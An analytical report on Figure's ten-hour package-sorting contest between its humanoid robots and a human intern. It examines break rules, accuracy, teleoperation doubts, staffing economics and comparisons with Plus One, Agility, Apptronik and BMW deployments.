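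The length of the contest also partly determined who won. An eight-hour shift would have required the same 50 minutes of breaks but given the intern less time to make up for them. If both sides had kept the same pace, the robots would have won by about 80 packages. In a twelve-hour contest at that pace, the law would normally have given him a second meal break and a third rest break, and the robots would have won by about 475.

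These results assume his pace would not have changed. He would probably have been faster over eight hours, with less time to tire, and slower over twelve. But a rule about lunch breaks affected who won as much as any small difference in skill did.

BeInCrypto and ProPakistani both cautioned that Gérard's lead might not last a full working week, because the robots can continue from one shift to the next. One person would lose to robots that ran all week, since nobody works 168 hours, but a warehouse open around the clock would use several people. If they all averaged 2.79 seconds per package over their shifts, they would stay 1.5 percent ahead of the robots all week. The more serious doubt is whether someone who worked at Gérard's pace one day could do it again the next.

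### How they worked and the sore forearm

Gérard worked in fast stretches separated by breaks, while the robots worked more slowly but almost without stopping. Notebookcheck, which watched the stream a few days after the contest, reported that the robot sometimes needed a little longer to work out what to do. According to ForkLog, the job was still hard for robots because it demands quick reactions and fine control of the hands.

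Digital Today reported that the work gave Gérard blisters on his fingers and pain in his left arm and lower back. He said he would have quit if the contest had lasted another 30 minutes.

Adcock congratulated the intern on X and wrote, "He said his left forearm is basically broken", followed by a laughing emoji. This was a joke about soreness, but Live in the Future's results table lists the intern's condition after the shift as "Broken forearm". ForkLog described the forearm as sore, and nothing in the other accounts suggests a fracture.

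A person who is sore and ready to quit after ten hours has probably worked faster than they could manage five days a week. If the intern did, an industrial engineer would give him a performance rating above 100 percent, meaning faster than a normal working pace, before using his 2.55 seconds per package to set a standard. If his rating were 110 percent, for example, a normal pace would be 2.81 seconds per package before any allowance for rest, almost the same as the robots' average.

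### What one contestant can show

Luck with individual packages probably didn't decide the result. Suppose each side's time per package has a standard deviation of one second, and one package's time doesn't affect the next. Over nearly 13,000 packages each, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 0.012 seconds. The actual difference was 0.042 seconds, more than three times as much.

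Gérard won by 192 packages, or about eight minutes at his working pace. He would have lost if he had taken one more rest break, and might have lost if he had waited longer for the bathroom. A few more robot resets would have widened his lead.

The contest is much weaker evidence about people in general. Assuming that workers' averages have a standard deviation of 10 percent, Gérard's result only narrows the average worker's time to between about 2.2 and 3.3 seconds per package over a whole shift. The robots' 2.83 seconds is near the middle of that range, so the robots could be considerably faster or slower than most people.

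Gérard also wasn't a random worker. He isn't known to have sorted packages professionally, and someone with years of practice might waste fewer movements or know how to spare their forearm. But he was probably young, and he worked in front of a large audience, which would encourage anyone to push harder than usual. Figure hasn't said how it chose him or whether he had practised. If several employees had tried the job and Figure had picked the fastest, his pace would overstate what people can do.

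The intern worked for Figure, so the company controlled both sides of the test. That isn't evidence that anyone fixed the result, and the robots lost, but a narrow defeat also suited Figure because it had claimed they worked at about human speed. An outside organiser could have removed the doubt by choosing the contestants and checking that both belts supplied the same packages.

The score also gives no credit for accuracy, because Figure published no error counts for either side. Humanoid Guide pointed out this gap, and added that nobody had reported how often people intervened. The omission could matter a great deal:

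- If Gérard placed 98 percent of his packages correctly and the robots 95 percent, his lead in correct packages was about 570, three times the official margin.
- If he rushed and placed 93 percent correctly while the robots managed 95 percent, the robots won by about 75.

The robots would have come out ahead if their correct-placement rate had been about 1.5 percentage points higher than the intern's. A counting error of the same size on one side could also have reversed the result. Someone could check the placements and the counts using a recording that shows both belts clearly, and ten hours of footage is manageable to review.

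### Adcock's forecast

After the contest, Adcock wrote, "This is the last time a human will ever win". How likely that is depends on which human he meant and how long the contest would be.

If Gérard repeated his score in a ten-hour rematch under the same rules, the robots would have to handle 193 more packages than they did in the first contest to win, which means saving less than 0.05 seconds per package. Figure had reported 4.05 seconds per package in June 2025, so the robots' time had fallen by 30 percent in the eleven months before the contest. Another 1.5 percent looks easy by comparison, and Adcock would probably win that bet.

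Matching Gérard's working pace of 2.55 seconds a package is harder. The robots would have to cut their time by almost 10 percent, which would take about three months if they kept improving at the average rate of the previous eleven months. That rate may not have continued. Their time fell by nearly 7 percent a month in early 2025, from 5.0 to 4.05 seconds in about three months, but later improvement averaged only about 3 percent a month, even with a new robot. The packages changed between these tests, so the slowdown is uncertain, but gains usually become harder once the most obvious pauses are gone.

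"Ever" would also include the fastest professional sorters, whom nobody has timed at this belt. Dexterity's customer called 1.8 seconds per pick "super human", and a robot that fast would probably beat any human. Figure's robots would have to cut their contest time per package by another 36 percent to reach that pace.

Coverage of Figure from June to early December 2026 contains no report of a rematch or a newer package-handling speed. The company's later tests measured other things. In October a Figure 03 walked about 560 kilometres on a treadmill over nine days, taking 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The robot was attached to a power cable, and Adcock described the test as a way to find faults that short demonstrations don't reveal. The test provides some evidence about the endurance of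 the legs but doesn't measure how fast the hands can turn a package.

Adcock's announcements to his staff in November didn't include a package speed either. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, lists a finished design for the next robot, Figure 04, and a new hand that has more actuators than an entire robot and tracks its fingertips to the millimetre. The hand might reduce the missed grasps that slowed the robots in May. The company was also training a new model on 37.5 million videos. More data had made the older robot faster, but that data came from demonstrations of the same job, and Koetsier doesn't say what the new videos show.

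By December, public attention had moved to household work. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Adcock had answered Elon Musk's criticism of staged demonstrations with a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 finding an apple after someone moved the table. He also hoped that within six months a robot could do several hours of chores in any home.

No human has beaten the robots since May, but there is no record of anyone being given the chance, so the forecast remains untested. A rematch would be cheap for Figure, which already has the belt, the packages and more than 1,000 robots. It would be more informative with several experienced sorters, a relief worker during breaks and a count of the packages each side placed correctly.

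## Whether the result holds outside Figure's own demonstration

Nobody outside Figure has verified that the robots worked without remote control, and no customer has published how fast they do the same job. The best available evidence comes from the livestream, a machine built for similar work, and sites where humanoids do other jobs.

### Whether people controlled the robots

Suspicion of teleoperation began with the robots' gestures. TechRadar reported that one robot appeared to touch its head, which some viewers took for an operator adjusting a virtual-reality headset. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the gestures occurred because the robot lifts its arm whenever it turns, according to The Star.

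Anyone with the recording could check this explanation by looking at how often the gesture occurs. A learned movement should recur at nearly every turn, whereas an operator would adjust a headset only now and then. But even an odd gesture wouldn't prove that a person was in control. Figure's earlier package-handling policies learned from teleoperators' demonstrations, and if this one did too, it could have copied someone who kept touching their headset.

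The pace is better evidence against continuous remote control. An operator would have had to handle a package every 2.885 seconds through the robot's hands, with some delay and little sense of touch. The intern, using his own hands, averaged about 2.55 seconds per package while working and ended the day in pain. The repeated misses that Pain described also look more like a policy's errors than a person's, because most people would correct them after one or two attempts.

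Occasional remote help is harder to rule out. If an operator took over for one package in 50, for ten seconds each time, they would step in about 25 times an hour, for a total of about four minutes. Viewers might not notice, and the average pace would barely change, but a warehouse would need a person on call for every group of robots.

The continuous stream ruled out some kinds of deception. Figure couldn't pick the best of many attempts, as a company can for a short video, and a long stop would have shown on the counter. But a camera pointed at a conveyor can't show whether a robot is receiving commands from a human operator. The length of the run doesn't rule that out either, because a team of operators could cover 200 hours in 25 eight-hour shifts.

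Figure has a valuation near $40 billion and, as Humanoid Guide noted, uses such demonstrations to convince customers and investors. TechRadar's reporter, who doubted the teleoperation theory, was therefore too generous in writing that Figure had no reason to lie. Still, many employees would have known about a hidden team of operators, and exposure would have badly hurt the company.

Adcock has also overstated his robots' work before. In February 2025 he wrote that a "fleet" of Figure robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot worked at the plant at any time, and that it was practising outside production hours. This is a reason to want evidence beyond Adcock's own account of the livestream, though it doesn't show that his account is wrong.

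Jungco pointed out that the results came from Figure's own stream, not an independent audit. A useful audit could be short. Figure says Helix-02 runs entirely on the robot, so an inspector could disconnect one robot from every network for an hour and see whether it kept its pace. The inspector could also test the robots on a few hundred packages they had never handled.

### How many robots one station needs

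One station handled about 1,248 packages an hour, but Figure didn't disclose how many robots it used to keep that station running. Three were at the station at any one time, and the name tags suggest at least five took part. A buyer pays for all of them, including those charging or under repair.

The table shows the station's output per robot owned, calculated from Figure's published total and assuming that the station runs all week.

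| Robots owned | Packages per hour for each robot | Packages per week for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 624 | 105,000 |
| 3 | 416 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 250 | 42,000 |

People need relief too, and staffing one station for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. At Adcock's benchmark of three seconds per package, each person handles 48,000 packages a week. A robot in a team of three or four therefore handles more packages in a week than one employee, but a robot in a team of five handles fewer.

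Most of each robot's advantage over a person comes from working nights and weekends, so the comparison changes if the warehouse runs only one eight-hour shift, five days a week. One person can staff the station except during breaks. If a battery lasts four hours, the warehouse needs two robots to avoid a gap for charging, and each handles about 25,000 packages a week, roughly half as many as the person.

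A large site could share spare robots among many stations. If each robot worked for four hours and charged for one, ten stations would need 12.5 robots on average. With 14, the site would handle about 890 packages an hour per robot owned, more than twice the result for a single station with three. Figure's small demonstration may therefore understate the robots' productivity in a large fleet. This advantage would disappear if the hourly swaps Timm saw on the first day were necessary, for example because each robot needed two hours to cool down.

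Figure hasn't published a price for its robots, so any cost comparison is rough. Its competitor Agility Robotics has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 of its Digit humanoids over three years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). That is about $100,000 per robot per year. At that price, three Figure robots would cost as much as 4.2 employees at about $71,000 a year each, and five would cost as much as 4.2 employees at about $119,000. The price is only a guide because Agility's customer is a related party and the order depends on milestones.

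### A machine built for parcel induction

Plus One Robotics, a Texas company that makes parcel-handling robots, streamed its own eight-hour demonstration in May 2026. Robotics & Automation News reported that the company's system made 19,784 picks at an average of 1.45 seconds each. That is about twice the throughput of Figure's station.

Both averages appear to be based on elapsed time. Dividing eight hours by 19,784 picks gives 1.46 seconds per pick, and Plus One's stated rate of 2,488 picks an hour implies that the system ran for about seven hours and 57 minutes. The company either lost very little time or stopped counting a few minutes early.

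The jobs may not have been the same, however. Robotics & Automation News describes parcels of varying size, shape and weight but doesn't mention turning the barcode, which is the slowest and most delicate part of Figure's job. If Plus One's machine moved every parcel without turning it, about half of the flat bags would arrive barcode-down by chance. A belt with a scanner only underneath would then receive about 1,240 readable bags an hour. Figure's station would produce nearly as many readable packages, about 1,185 an hour at 95 percent correct placement. With cube-shaped boxes, only one in six would land barcode-down, and Plus One's machine would deliver about 410 readable boxes an hour.

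In a centre with cameras on every side, the dedicated machine would keep its full twofold lead, so the choice of scanner could matter more than the choice of robot.

The number of arms also matters, but it isn't in the coverage. If two arms shared the work, each took about 2.9 seconds per parcel, almost exactly the pace of Figure's humanoid. That would mean one humanoid was about as fast as one industrial arm, though a warehouse manager might care only about the whole system's output for its price and floor space.

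Plus One's systems also operate under what Robotics 24/7's *Plus One Robotics Parcel Handling Systems Surpass 500M Picks* describes as "supervised autonomy", in which people remain available to help the software. It is unclear whether anyone helped Figure's robots during the eight-hour stream. Remote assistance is an accepted way to run such machines, so a buyer could accept it from Figure too if the company disclosed how often it was necessary.

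Plus One has a much longer record with customers. Plus One Robotics (2026) announced in April that its robots had passed two billion picks, double the total two years earlier. The second billion works out to about 1.4 million picks a day, which would take 46 stations like Figure's running nonstop. The company reported the total itself and included pallet unloading as well as induction, but the robots did the work in customers' operations.

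### The case for a humanoid

A humanoid can be worth buying even if it isn't the fastest machine at any single job. It can stand where a person stands, so the warehouse doesn't have to rebuild the station, and it can in principle move to another job when the parcels run out.

A small depot might receive 7,500 packages a day. Plus One's machine would finish them in about three hours and then stand idle. A humanoid would take six hours and could spend the last two hours of the shift on other work. At a large hub, where parcels arrive all day, the humanoid would have no spare hours, so the faster machine would be the better choice.

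Figure makes a stronger claim for jobs that combine handling with walking. Its *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that fixed automation and ordinary robot arms can't do a job that requires picking out parts, stepping to reach them and then pulling a heavy cart. The conveyor job is a poor example of this advantage because the robot stays at one belt, where its legs are mainly useful for walking to the charger.

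Legs may not be necessary even for a robot that does several jobs. Amazon told Fortune (2024) that it hadn't decided whether to use humanoids in the long term and wanted to test other designs, perhaps with wheels. BMW Group says it chose Hexagon's AEON robot, which has a human-like upper body on wheels, for its plant in Leipzig.

The bigger uncertainty is how much preparation each new job takes. Brad Porter, a former head of robotics at Amazon, argued in the same Fortune article that there wasn't enough data to train robots to work safely in different settings. Figure has made progress on this since the livestream. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded 56 percent of the time in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. A gain that large suggests the data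 problem is solvable. But a warehouse couldn't use a robot that failed 44 percent of the time at a new job, so for now the warehouse would still have to allow time for training on site.

### Hurst's remark and Agility's record

When asked about Figure's livestream, Agility cofounder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." According to Humanoid Guide, he meant the work of Agility's Digit robot for customers including Amazon, the parts maker Schaeffler and the warehouse operator GXO.

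The dates support him, at least for GXO. Digit's pilot there began in late 2023 and led to a commercial contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit was therefore doing paid work in a customer's warehouse almost two years before Figure's livestream.

But Digit does a different job. At GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. Totes are rigid and uniform, and Digit doesn't have to find a label or turn anything over in its fingers. The totes are also larger than the packages on Figure's belt, so comparing the robots' speeds directly would be unfair to Digit.

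Figure's speed can't be compared with that of Agility's Digit robots at GXO's Flowery Branch site, because nobody has published how many hours Digit worked to reach its total. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) gave that total as more than 100,000 totes. Figure's station reached 100,000 packages in about 80 hours. Agility lists three robots at GXO, but Nexithon Technologies found no published figures for totes per robot per hour, hours per robot, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person.

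Agility has far more operating time. The Robot Report puts it at more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, equal to 325 runs of 200 hours. Nexithon Technologies counts only one of those sites as a customer-confirmed deployment. It also reports an accuracy of about 98 percent "while on-task" at GXO, which excludes time when Digit wasn't working.

Hurst's other examples are weaker. Amazon said in 2023 that it would begin testing Digit, which is not regular use. Schaeffler says it has three of the robots, while Agility lists eight in its slides. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, so few customers can have been paying much for Digit's labour.

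Agility's Digit offers better evidence that a humanoid can do more than one job. The company says Digit performs several unrelated tasks at GXO, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

### Productivity targets at GXO

GXO also plans to test Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, against productivity targets the two companies have agreed on. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the trials will begin in 2027 in working warehouses and will include packing and sorting. GXO intends to take up to 1,000 robots over four years, but only if they meet the performance and safety targets.

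This arrangement would remove several of the doubts about Figure's result, because the customer supplies the goods, helps to set the human benchmark and loses money if the benchmark is too easy. Apollo has already reached 96 percent of a human benchmark in tests such as collecting parts into kits, according to 商傳媒's Taiwanese news report *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Figure's robots reached 98.5 percent of the intern's total in the ten-hour contest, but the tasks differ and the report doesn't give the human benchmark in items per hour.

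GXO's humanoids are close to human speed, but the company's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said it has yet to see a return on them.

### Figure's robots at BMW

The strongest evidence from a Figure customer comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2025 the older Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from a container there and positioned them for welding. BMW Group reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

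At BMW, Figure 02 moved 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. This is far slower than in the livestream, but the robot had to carry large parts across a work cell and position them to within millimetres. It also had to keep time with the welding machines, so a faster robot might not have moved more parts. BMW's figures don't include a human time for the same work, so they can't show whether Figure 02 matched human speed.

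The robot at BMW ran for 1,250 hours over ten months, or about 215 weekdays. That averages less than six hours per weekday, although BMW says it worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It probably started with shorter sessions, since a BMW spokesperson had told Fortune that it would begin by loading parts "for short intervals during live production". Its total working time was still more than six times the length of the livestream, and it worked in a factory that needed the parts.

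Figure 03 came to Spartanburg in June 2026 for a job called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them (BMW Group, 2026). This is closer to real sorting than the livestream was in one respect, because the robot has to choose the correct slot for each part. A mistake could also put the wrong part in front of an assembly worker.

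Neither BMW nor Figure gave a speed, an error rate or hours worked when they announced the new job. A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the company was still validating the application and gathering experience, and wasn't ready to say how many robots it aimed to use (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*). According to the same article, two robots can alternate, one working while the other charges. If two are enough, BMW needs fewer robots per station than the three Figure kept at its conveyor.

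None of this work involves parcels. Coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no carrier using Figure 03 to turn packages for a scanner, and Koetsier's November list of company announcements doesn't include a logistics contract. The only published pace for Figure 03 at that job still comes from Figure's own conveyor.
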